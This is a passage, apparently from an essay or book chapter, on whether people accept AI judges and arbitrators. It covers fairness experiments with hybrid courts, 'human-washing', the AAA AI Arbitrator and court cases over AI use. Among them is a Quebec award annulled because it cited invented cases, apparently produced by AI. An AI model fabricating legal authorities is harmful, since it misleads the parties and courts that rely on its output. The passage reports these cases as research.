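This is awkward for the view that only humans should judge. Its defenders want a judge who weighs the arguments, considers the builder's side of the story and answers for the ruling. A judge who glances at the file does little of this. Participants may care less about these things than philosophers do, or they may have assumed that even a brief review included them. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, lists several such assumptions. People expect a human to consider individual circumstances, be open to persuasion, explain the decision and take the blame if it is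 wrong, but a particular reviewer may do none of these things.

People may also feel that they know what a human judge does. In research reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people rated how well they understood the decisions of a human expert or an algorithm. Both ratings were lower when people first had to explain how the expert or algorithm would actually decide, but the drop was larger for the human. A builder who sees a judge's name on the ruling may imagine that the judge read her invoices and considered whether the owner's memory was reliable, without asking whether that happened.

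The hybrid closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer also reports that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. Yet an earlier analysis of more than 4,800 responses, summarised by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), found a smaller gap between human and AI judges among Black participants than among White ones.

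Distrust of human judges could explain the smaller gap, but not why the hybrid court still fell short of the human court among Black liberals, since both courts had a human judge. Some Black liberals may have suspected that a judge would follow the algorithm's harsh recommendations and ignore its lenient ones. A court therefore can't assume that giving a judge the final say will reassure the people who trust the court least.

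### How much the human has to do

Other experiments also found that involving a human helps, but their results differ on whether more involvement helps more. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) showed 264 people a legal decision and told them it came from a human, an AI, or the two together. People rated the AI's decision lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness (how a decision-maker treats people). They rated the hybrid decision much like the human one.

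This fits the larger experiments, but the study compared kinds of judge, not amounts of review. It was also small. If the three groups were equal, each had 88 people, and a study of that size would miss a difference as large as the gap in the bail story about four times in ten. The hybrid and the human could still really differ.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied the amount of human involvement, though in government decisions rather than court rulings. They asked 1,598 Americans about predicting where violent crime would happen, choosing which applicants a school should admit, and settling refugees where they were likely to find work. Each participant was assigned one of four procedures, read all three scenarios with that procedure, and rated it without learning the outcome of any case.

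| Who decided | Fairness (1 to 7) | Expected accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who always did a separate analysis as well as seeing the computer's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relied on the computer and only sometimes did a separate analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer that no human could override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the computer alone 0.25 points lower on fairness than the human alone. Adding occasional human analysis closed 0.20 points of that gap, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the court experiments. But when the human always did a separate analysis, the rating was 0.36 points higher than with occasional analysis, and well above the rating for a human working alone.

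The kind of task may explain the disagreement. All three government decisions depended on a prediction, and people thought predictions would be best if a human and a computer both analysed every case. This belief explained a considerable part of that arrangement's advantage over a human alone. A second analysis may seem to add less when the question is what sentence someone deserves, although bail also depends on a prediction. The descriptions of the human's role also differed, and people may be more troubled to read that a human will usually do no analysis than that a judge reviewed the case briefly.

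The same study suggests that a good accuracy record might not close the gap. Participants expected the computer alone to be about as accurate as the human alone, yet still thought it less fair. But in the bail story, beliefs about accuracy seemed to explain part of the gap.

Some older results are less favourable to hybrids. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but purely human decisions still seemed fairer than those. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe Nagtegaal's study of public employees, in which a human and an algorithm together scored between a human alone and an algorithm alone, though not significantly below the human.

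### What reviewers do with a recommendation

A human's final say helps the builder get a correct ruling only if the human would change a wrong recommendation and leave a right one alone. The evidence from real courts is mostly about tools that predict reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override these tools, and that there is little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. Judges can see things that a tool's data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but they can also be misled by a defendant's manner or their own tiredness. Huq cites a study of probation officers in which overrides lowered accuracy overall.

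Reviewers can also agree too readily. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who received advice from an AI, and found that these professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Reviewers might find an AI judge's recommendation even harder to reject than a risk score or hiring advice, because it would be a finished judgment and they would have to write another if they disagreed.

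*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision-making tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the humans and raised it when the AI was not.

The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose an AI judge is right with probability *a*, and that each claim can only succeed or fail. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong rulings but also overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The accuracy after review is

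*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Review therefore helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong ruling as a right one if the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95 percent of the time.

The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases if a hypothetical reviewer corrected 40 percent of the wrong rulings and overturned 4 percent of the right ones.

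| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rulings before review | 800 | 950 | 990 |
| Wrong rulings corrected | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Right rulings overturned | 32 | 38 | 40 |
| Right rulings after review | 848 | 932 | 954 |

This reviewer improves the rulings of the weakest AI judge but makes those of the other two worse, despite being ten times as likely to overturn a wrong ruling as a right one. The reviewer might also harm some parties more than others. A judge who liked the builder might reverse the AI's more accurate ruling against her, and the café owner would then have to pay $40,000.

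### Human-washing

Human-washing means using a human's nominal role to make an automated system look better than it is. Wilson and colleagues compare it to greenwashing, in which companies understate the harm they do to the environment. In the 2026 article, Chen and colleagues warn of human-washing because their participants gave a brief review as much credit as a thorough one. If a court added a judge to a biased AI and none of the rulings changed, the court could seem more legitimate without being so.

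Wilson and colleagues also draw on Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms lets agencies adopt flawed ones and avoid accountability for the harm they cause. In a court, the builder might complain about the AI and be told that a judge made the decision, then complain about the judge and be told that the AI had tested well. Tasioulas thinks the court owes it to her to answer for dismissing her claim, which a judge who signed without reading her evidence could hardly do.

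She might also lose some legal protection. Under European data protection law, certain rights to information and explanation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues point out that a system with some human involvement may fall outside these rules, which gives its owners a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does.

Regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's data protection regulator requires human input to be meaningful. The EU's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) notes that courts may give this role to the judges who use the systems. Judges have more legal training and independence than most overseers, but neither gives them time to read a long file, and the arithmetic applies to them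 too.

### The choice between real and nominal review

If a human really reviews an accurate AI judge's recommendations, the reviewer will reintroduce some human errors, and the court may lose the accuracy it wanted from the AI. If the human merely signs them, the court keeps that accuracy, but people may accept their losses because they wrongly believe a person judged their case. In-Mind describes the same problem in medicine. If an AI diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors 80 percent, it is unclear how the doctors could reliably tell which of the AI's diagnoses to reject, yet their approval may make patients trust the diagnoses more.

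The dilemma is less severe where the AI judge is no better than a human, because real review should then improve the rulings. The AI may be no better at deciding what somebody said in a kitchen, even if it is much better at contract law. A court could ask the human judge to hear the builder and the owner and decide whom to believe, and leave the signature rule to the AI. A human would then decide the part of the case that the builder most resents losing.

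A court could also give reviewers a narrower job than deciding the case again. They might change a ruling only if it cited a case that did not exist, failed to address one of the builder's arguments, or would cause exceptional hardship. Checking a citation doesn't require better judgment than the AI's, so it should introduce few errors. Assessing hardship does require judgment, but the court could limit how often reviewers changed rulings for that reason and publish their explanations. The court would have to describe this role accurately, since people who hear that a judge has the final say will probably imagine a broader one.

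The court could instead decide without a human and give the builder reasons specific to her case. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment on simpler decisions, giving such reasons closed most of the gap. If the reasons were true, the court would not depend on people overestimating how much a human had done.

### Telling people how little review took place

An honest court might tell the builder that a judge had spent four minutes on her case. The experiments give some idea of how people would react, because participants read a description of the human's role. Those who read about a brief review still rated the hybrid court as highly as a human one. Those who read that officials would usually rely on the computer still thought this fairer than the computer alone. So disclosure might not bring the gap back.

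This also complicates the charge that people approve of nominal review because of a false belief. These people were not deceived about how much work the human did, and they may have thought, reasonably, that even a brief look would catch the worst mistakes. If they were wrong about that, telling them how long the review took would not correct them. A court would also have to tell them how often reviewers changed a recommendation and whether the changes were right.

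In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, occasional human analysis scored slightly lower than a human alone, after adjusting for how accurate people expected each procedure to be. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it hints that people may care when human review is light. They may therefore accept a lightly supervised computer partly because they believe it is accurate. A scandal over its mistakes could damage both its reputation and that of the judges who signed its rulings.

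"Brief" is also a mild way to describe the judge's review. The builder might react differently if she learned that the judge had approved 998 of the last 1,000 recommendations, or had never opened her file. The timing could matter too. Participants read about the review as part of the story, whereas the losing company in Milo's arbitration grew angrier when it learned afterwards who had drafted the award.

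A more direct test would have people argue a case and lose it, with a judge's name on every ruling. Researchers would tell some people before the hearing how long the judge would spend on the case and how often that judge changed the AI's recommendations. They would tell others only after they lost, and never tell the rest. Everyone could then appeal at a small cost. If only the people told late appealed more often than those never told, courts would have good reason to tell litigants at the start. If the people told at the start also appealed more often, the hybrid court's advantage would depend partly on keeping litigants uninformed.

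## What people have done when a machine ruled against them

In most experiments on AI judges, participants read about somebody else's loss. A few researchers have instead let a machine decide how much money participants themselves took home. Outside the laboratory, some people who believed a machine had helped decide their case have asked a court to undo the result.

### Fined by a computer

Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, set up a game in which players who broke a rule chose who would punish them. Each group had four contributors and an observer. In every round, each contributor received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every point put in earned each of the four contributors half a point, so the group earned most when everyone put in everything, but each contributor could gain by holding some back. The researchers paid players for one randomly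 chosen round, with 200 points worth €7.40.

Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 points faced a penalty, and chose whether a computer or the observer would impose it. A player who contributed 100 points, for example, gained 50 by holding back the rest. In one version of the game, the penalty for this was 95 points, whether the computer or the observer imposed it. In another, the computer picked either 95 or 150 points at random, while the observer could choose between the two. In a third, the instructions did not specify the size of the penalty.

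Players who had held back a lot tended to prefer the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected an observer to be annoyed by what they had done. If people in court felt the same way, a café owner who admitted telling the builder to go ahead, and relied only on the missing signature, might prefer a judge that would not think less of her for it.

After the penalty, players rated how fair it was. They generally rated the computer and the observer about equally. But when the observer could have imposed the heavier penalty and chose the lighter one, players thought this fairer than when the computer happened to pick the lighter one. They showed no clear difference for the heavier penalty. So players seem to have given a human credit for mercy, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez might expect, without blaming a machine more than a human for being harsh.

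The people who lost the most money saw no fairness gap, which seems encouraging for AI judges, but the result applies better to a court that offers an AI judge than to one that imposes it. Each player rated only the punisher they had picked, so players who disliked computers could avoid them. The players also knew they had broken the rule, whereas the builder thinks she is in the right. And the computer only looked up a number or, in effect, tossed a coin, so it never had to decide whom to believe.

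### Choosing the machine, then preferring the human

In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), the economists Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan compared what people choose with how they feel afterwards. In an online experiment, more than 200 people in Britain and Germany earned money that either another person or an algorithm could then redistribute between them. Over 60 percent chose the algorithm, and Chugunova and Luhan found that concern about human bias did not explain the choice.

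Participants still thought more highly of human decisions. This fits Tyler, Huo and Lind's finding that people judge a procedure differently once they know the result. So the builder's consent to an AI judge would be a poor guide to how she would react to losing.

The ratings in that experiment depended mainly on how much money people got and on their own ideas of a fair division. People tolerated a decision that departed from their ideal if they could see a principle of fairness behind it, but they reacted very badly to decisions that fitted no principle. The builder may tolerate a ruling that applies the signature rule, even if she thinks the rule is a bad one, because she can see what it is for. A ruling that gave her $13,000 for no apparent reason might annoy her more, even though it would leave her better off.

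Neither of these experiments compared people who won with people who lost, so they can't show whether a machine makes losing harder or is just less popular with everyone. Gizem Yalcin, Sarah Lim and colleagues made that comparison in *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), which reports ten studies of how customers react when a company accepts or rejects them. In a typical study, people imagined applying for something such as a bank loan, then learned that either an algorithm or an employee had approved or rejected their application.

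People who were accepted felt less positive about the decision when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. The difference was smaller among people who were rejected. The researchers think people like to take personal credit for good news, which is easier when another person has evaluated and approved them, while bad news is easy to blame on somebody else whether a person or an algorithm delivers it.

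If courts worked like this, the café owner would miss the human judge, and the builder would be about equally unhappy either way. That would be surprising, and it would answer a question the John Smith stories left open because John never won. But this is only weak evidence about courts. A bank that refuses a loan hasn't ruled that the applicant failed to prove what she said, and most of these applicants had nothing real to lose. Their reactions were also mainly about the company, and a rejected customer can go to another bank without accepting that the first one was right.

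### An arbitrator waiting for cases

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator comes closer to an AI judge. It handles two-party construction disputes using only documents. The builder's dispute would fit if she were willing to put her account of the conversation in writing and not face the owner in person.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and correct mistakes. It then prepares a timeline and a list of the main issues, which the parties can comment on. Next, the AI analyses the issues, gets feedback from a human arbitrator and drafts an award, which the human revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft.

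The builder could therefore confirm before the decision that the decision-maker had understood her claim, a chance few courts offer. If she lost, she could not easily say that it had missed her point about the rewiring. But she could not find out whether the human had changed anything in the draft, so she could not rule out human-washing.

The system learned from arbitrators' past awards in such cases, more than 1,500 of them according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

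Both sides must agree to use the AI. Many building contracts already send disputes to the Association, but National Law Review points out that those clauses don't automatically opt anyone in to the AI. The parties can agree in advance or after a dispute begins, but by then they may agree on very little, and a customer being asked for $40,000 has no obvious reason to want a faster decision.

The tool opened for cases in November 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The Association's description of the tool cites "early results" in which cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less, but it doesn't give the number of cases or awards. The Association had predicted almost the same savings before it had results, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The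 AI Arbitrator* (2025), so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many cases they are based on.

This slow start is weak evidence that people reject AI judges, because four months is a short time for a service that covers one kind of dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives the Association's estimate that a case takes 30 to 45 days even with the AI, and most companies sign new contracts before any dispute arises. Both sides must also agree to use the service, whereas Chugunova and Luhan's participants could each choose an algorithm on their own. If 60 percent of parties were willing, and each party's willingness was independent of its opponent's, both sides would agree in only 36 percent of disputes.

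The Association also offers a Resolution Simulator, in which one side submits its own case and sees how the AI might decide it. Quinn Emanuel report that the Association hopes this will make people less sceptical. It could also lead fewer people to consent, because a builder who learned from the simulator that she would probably lose could decline the AI Arbitrator and have a human decide instead.

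### Loomis and the secret score

People who never agreed to let a machine decide their case have left a fuller record, because some of them went to court. Courts hear only from losers who are angry enough and rich enough to continue, and whose lawyers can find a legal ground. So these cases can show what some losers object to, but not how many losers mind.

In the best-known case, prosecutors said Eric Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison.

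In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis complained mainly of secrecy. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how his answers had been weighed. He also objected that the score relied on statistics about groups of people and took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that judges could consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and that reports containing it must carry written warnings about the tool's limits. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

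Loomis lost largely because a human had the final say. His complaint would have been stronger if COMPAS had sentenced him alone, and publishing its method would have answered much of it. He was asking for the means to challenge the score, which is what someone would want if he cared about accuracy and doubted that the score was accurate. So his case is poor evidence that people reject machines they know to be accurate.

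### A gamer, an arbitrator and the Galápagos

John LaPaglia buys computer games through Steam, an online shop owned by Valve. He claimed that Valve had used its market power to overcharge him by an estimated $3,266.72. An arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected it entirely in January 2025.

LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, his lawyer, Morrow (2025), argued that the arbitrator had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, refused to look at an expert report on Valve's share of the market, and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. Morrow also complained that the award left out LaPaglia's claim about a faulty game.

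The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was weak. He had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last written arguments, over a period that included Christmas. The award described Roblox, a children's game platform, as succeeding with horror elements, which nobody had mentioned at the hearing. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that passage, and it answered that this seemed likely.

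A 2025 post on Volokh's legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, described the claim as "iffy", partly because of this reliance on ChatGPT. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently punished LaPaglia's own lawyers in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had made up.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition without deciding who was right. The court had no power to hear it because the dispute raised no question of federal law and LaPaglia had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake. By then, according to Valve, a court in Washington state had confirmed the award.

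LaPaglia would probably have challenged the award even if he had been certain that the arbitrator wrote every word. His petition listed two other grounds before the one about AI. Lawyers trying to cancel an award will use any argument that might work, so the AI claim doesn't prove that he minded the use of AI. But anyone who loses a case and finds an odd sentence in the ruling can now challenge it on the suspicion that AI wrote it.

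### The award that cited nothing real

A Quebec association of care residences had a stronger case. It and another claimant, Osman, took the public health body Santé Québec to arbitration. The arbitrator dismissed their claims for missing the 90-day limit in their agreement. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the analysis section of the award cited six authorities. Three court cases, an academic article and an earlier award did not exist, and the sixth authority was a real decision that did not support the point it was cited for.

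The losers gave the Quebec Superior Court two reasons to cancel the award. As the Commercial Litigation Blog explains, Quebec's Civil Code allowed three years for such claims, and they argued that a contract could not shorten this to 90 days. They also argued that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI. In April 2026, the court rejected the first argument and accepted the second. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind to be publicly reported.

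Sookman (2026), in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, reproduces much of the judgment in translation. The court relied on an old principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. The parties had chosen a particular person, and if something else decided the case, they had not really been heard. Santé Québec objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. The court answered that it needed only to find this more likely than not, and that the invented authorities were enough evidence.

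The court cancelled the award for how the arbitrator made it, after refusing to cancel it for what it decided. That seems to support the view that only a human may judge, but the court also relied heavily on the award's errors. The judge took the invented cases as evidence that the arbitrator had stopped checking, and thought this had probably affected the result. He also said that a ruling with a few false references, or one in which AI had only helped with the drafting, might survive. The claimants won a new arbitrator, who could still decide that they had filed too late.

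If the arbitrator had used a more accurate AI that supported every sentence with real cases, the care residences would probably never have known. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without glaring signs such as hallucinations. The cases that reach court are therefore mostly ones in which a machine, or somebody, got something visibly wrong. Losers might be just as angry to learn that an accurate machine had secretly decided their case, but they are unlikely to find out.

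A false citation can also damage a ruling even when nobody has proved where the citation came from. In November 2026, Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reported a Canadian Federal Court decision about a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The judge said the false citation undermined the decision to take away his refugee status.

The same mistakes might not be enough to cancel an award in the United States, where federal law lets courts do so only on a few grounds, such as an arbitrator's bias or misconduct. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough. An American in the care residences' position could be just as unwilling to accept the award and still be bound by it.

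### Suing the judge

A litigant in Nevada named Phillips sued the state judge in his case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought". He objected that no human had made the decision. As the federal court described it, his complaint did not depend on the AI having made a mistake.

American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act, and that the judge had lost her authority by delegating all of her work. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (August 2026), the federal court held that she was immune even if everything he alleged was true, because issuing a ruling is a normal part of a judge's job.

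The federal court decided only that Phillips could not sue the judge, and never found out whether she had used AI. It did not decide that an AI's ruling would be valid if a judge merely signed it. Volokh notes in Reason that litigants can still object to AI use on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings against the judge. Phillips's case shows that at least one person cared enough about the absence of a human to sue over it, although he too had lost something and wanted it back.

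### What the parties had agreed to

None of these four people or groups had agreed to the use of a machine. LaPaglia's contract promised "a neutral arbitrator", which his lawyer took to mean a human one. The care residences had chosen a person by name. Loomis and Phillips were in public courts, where nobody had offered them a choice. They objected partly to getting something other than what they had been promised, and a person can resent that even if the substitute is better.

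A builder who had signed up for the AI Arbitrator could not make that complaint. Consent to an assistant's help decided the challenge in Milo's arbitration, and American courts may take a similar view of an award that both sides knew an AI would draft. Troutman Pepper Locke expect losers to argue instead about whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgement. An award that no human had signed would be easier to challenge. Amy Schmitz, another law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thinks it questionable whether courts would enforce one under federal arbitration law.

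The number of challenges to such awards will be a poor measure of acceptance, because American law allows so few grounds that a furious loser may have nothing to file, and the sums are often too small to justify a lawyer. Whether losers pay without being chased would be a more useful measure. Building firms also have repeated disputes, so the Association could compare how many firms that lost through the AI Arbitrator agree to use it for their next dispute with how many that lost before an ordinary arbitrator agree to the same one when offered it again.

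## Whether AI could hold legitimacy on a high court

A building firm that dislikes an AI arbitrator can choose a human one for its next dispute, but nobody can opt out of a high court's rulings. Suppose the builder's case reached her country's highest court, which used it to decide whether spoken approval can ever replace a signature that a contract requires. If the judges decided that it can't, builders with no part in the case would lose money too. They would have had no hearing, so the court could not win their acceptance by listening patiently.

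The builder could not appeal any further. She could only hope that the legislature would change the rule or the court would overturn its own ruling. When a ruling interprets a constitution, an ordinary law often can't reverse it.

High courts also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that American judges would control neither the army nor public money. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. They could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent in the army. An AI on a high court would also need presidents, governors and police officers to obey rulings they opposed.

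### Loyalty that survives a loss

The political scientist David Easton attributed such obedience to diffuse support, which is lasting loyalty to an institution. He distinguished it from specific support, which is satisfaction with what the institution has been doing. *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt, 2026) compares diffuse support to a fan's attachment to a sports team. Fans are unhappy when their team loses but remain fans, though too many losing seasons can drive them away.

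Researchers usually measure diffuse support by asking people about proposals to weaken a court. Davis and Hitt, for example, use the statement that it might be better to do away with the Supreme Court if it started making a lot of unpopular decisions. Someone who hates the latest ruling but rejects that statement shows diffuse support.

In *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) tested whether this kind of loyalty helps people accept decisions they dislike. In an experiment within a national survey, Americans were more willing to accept an unwelcome policy from an institution they considered legitimate. Legitimacy increased acceptance more for the Supreme Court than for Congress. Party loyalty had no clear influence, which the researchers found puzzling.

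The source of this loyalty is less clear. In 1989, Gibson analysed a survey on whether the Supreme Court could get people to accept an unpopular group's right to demonstrate. He concluded that beliefs about the fairness of the Court's procedures had no influence. Tom Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski reanalysed his data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, allowing for indirect effects, and found that the data did not support his conclusion. If they are right, people who never go to court still care how it decides, and they might care whether a machine makes the decision.

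Ceremony may also contribute to a court's legitimacy. In an online experiment, American political scientists asked people which of three issues, such as whether the government may monitor internet searches without a warrant, mattered most to them. Everyone then read that the Supreme Court had ruled against their position on that issue. Some saw the news surrounded by pictures of a gavel, the Court's building and the robed justices, while others saw it surrounded by abstract shapes.

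About three-quarters of the participants said they would support a constitutional amendment to reverse the ruling. On average, seeing judicial pictures rather than shapes made no difference to acceptance. But among the two-thirds of people who seldom followed news about the Court, the judicial pictures strengthened the link between existing loyalty and acceptance. On a 0-to-1 scale, the most loyal people in this group were 0.28 points more accepting than the least loyal when they saw shapes, and 0.43 points more accepting when they saw the judicial pictures. The judicial pictures reduced acceptance among people with little loyalty.

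An AI justice could work in the same building and issue its rulings under the same seal. If symbols mainly strengthen what people already feel, keeping them would help with people who trusted the court and could make things worse with people who didn't. The experiment can't show whether the pictures would still have an effect if people knew that no human judge had made the decision.

### After Dobbs

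Support for the US Supreme Court fell after *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the June 2022 ruling that overturned the constitutional right to abortion the Court had recognised in 1973. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson, 2024) reports that the share of Americans who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court was 31.5 percent in July 2020 and 25.5 percent in March 2021. It was 45.0 percent just after the ruling and still 40.7 percent in February 2023. Researchers had long believed that one unpopular ruling did little harm to the Court's diffuse support. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *WashU Expert* (2022), Gibson thought the Court's legitimacy might be at greater risk than at any time since President Franklin Roosevelt attacked it in the 1930s.

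Gibson also found that in 2023, people's support for the rule of law predicted their loyalty to the Court much better than their opinion of *Dobbs* did. Such values might rebuild loyalty as anger fades. But he surveyed different people each time, so his data can't show whether anyone who had lost faith in the Court regained it.

Davis and Hitt are more pessimistic. In surveys from 2012 to 2016, Democrats and Republicans differed little in diffuse support. By September 2020, Democrats scored 0.11 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap widened in 2022 and remained at the end of 2024. Davis and Hitt blame a series of bitterly contested appointments and party-line rulings as well as *Dobbs*. On their account, people can forgive a court for one painful loss but eventually stop forgiving it if their group keeps losing.

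Recent polls mostly measure specific support. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that 33 percent of Americans approved of the Court's work in July 2026, the lowest figure since Gallup first asked in 2000. Van Green's *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) reports that 45 percent had a favourable opinion of the Court that month. In the same survey, on a question closer to diffuse support, 56 percent said the Court had the right amount of power and 32 percent said it had too much. Many people who dislike what the Court does apparently don't want to weaken it.

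People can also disapprove of a court while agreeing with most of its decisions. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found majority support for 11 of 13 decisions from the Court's latest term, yet 53 percent disapproved of how it was doing its job. An AI court whose decisions the public usually supported could be unpopular too.

Ruling against both parties also doesn't guarantee a court respect from either. In the term that ended in mid-2026, the Court rejected President Trump's tariffs and his order limiting birthright citizenship, but expanded his power to fire officials. Gallup found that Republicans' approval of the Court fell from 79 percent in September 2025 to 58 percent in July 2026, while Democrats' approval stayed close to 12 percent despite the rulings against Trump. Stohr, in *Trump’s attacks fuel Supreme Court’s sinking public approval*, attributes part of the fall to Trump's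 tirades after losing cases. Democrats already distrusted the Court, so a new and impartial AI court might do better, but a president who lost a case before it could attack it just as fiercely.

### People who will not defer to any court

Loyalty to a court also has limits when people think a ruling is morally wrong. In *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed a national sample of Americans before and after the Supreme Court let Oregon's law on physician-assisted suicide stand in 2006. Among people with strong moral convictions about assisted suicide, acceptance of the ruling depended on whether it matched those convictions, and their earlier opinion of the Court's legitimacy made little difference.

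The Association for Psychological Science's *Trust Your Gut?* describes a related study by Skitka, Lytle and Daniel Wisneski of whether people trusted the Court to decide the issue. Trust was lower among people with stronger moral convictions and higher among more religious people. Strong feelings about right and wrong therefore don't always have the same source or effect.

Someone who believes that assisted suicide is murder would not be consoled by proof that an AI justice had read the statute correctly. A human justice would face the same difficulty, so this isn't an objection to AI in particular. But some people may have a moral conviction that machines must never rule over humans. If they react as the people in these studies did, neither an excellent record nor the court's established prestige would persuade them to accept an AI justice.

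### Inheriting loyalty or earning it

A court can keep the public's loyalty for generations as its justices retire and die, which suggests that people can be more attached to the institution than to its members. An AI that joined an old court might therefore benefit from the public's existing loyalty to it. The AI's chances of being accepted would be best if it took one seat out of nine and if people valued the court mainly for upholding the law.

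However, loyalty has also shifted when the judges changed. Davis and Hitt trace part of Democrats' disaffection to the three new justices who joined between 2017 and 2020. If replacing a few justices with other people can weaken loyalty, replacing all of them with a machine could weaken it much more. People might see the result as a new court, despite its old name. Studies outside the United States suggest that younger courts are less able to get people to accept unwelcome rulings. Britain's industrial court of 1972 had full legal powers but lacked the unions' loyalty.

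An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. Participants would all read that the Supreme Court had ruled against them on an issue they cared about. Some would read that nine humans had decided the case, some that an AI held one of the nine seats, and the rest that an AI had replaced the whole court. If loyalty to the Court predicted acceptance equally well in every group, that loyalty would seem to carry over to the AI. If loyalty made no difference in the last group, a country that replaced its high court with an AI would have to build loyalty to the new court from scratch.

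Building legitimacy from scratch would be hard because a new court can't choose to start with popular cases. It might have to rule on abortion or a disputed election before most people had any experience of it, and the losing side would have no earlier rulings in its favor to remember.

### A justice without a party

The best argument for an AI justice is that many people think human justices don't do enough to keep politics out of their decisions. In a 2025 survey that Van Green reports, 86 percent of Americans said justices should keep their political views out of their decisions, but only 14 percent said they did a good or excellent job of it. Davis and Hitt show that in 1964, 1984 and 2004, some justices voted more like the other party's appointees than their own side's. By 2024, every Republican appointee was to the right of every Democratic one.

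An AI justice would not owe its job to a president, and it would have no reason to time its retirement so that a friendly president could name its successor. Senators can only ask human nominees whether they will be fair, but the public could check an AI's neutrality before it decided a real case. Testers could adapt Volokh's test for racial prejudice by changing the president's party in a dispute over presidential powers, repeat this with thousands of cases, and publish every answer.

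A model that passed a test of whether it treats two political parties alike would be more consistent than many people think human justices are. But it could still lean in a political direction, for example by always favouring presidents over legislatures, whichever party held the presidency. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of political opinions, and then shape the models' answers further. Testers can check whether a model treats two parties alike, but it is much harder to say what a neutral view of presidential power would be.

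Consistency might not make partisans more willing to accept an AI judge's decisions. In an experiment by Davis and Hitt, people's support for the rule of law affected whether they accepted a decision, but the effect depended on whether the decision favored their side. A loyal Republican who lost before an AI that tests had shown to be even-handed might conclude that the tests were rigged.

### Whether hard cases have right answers

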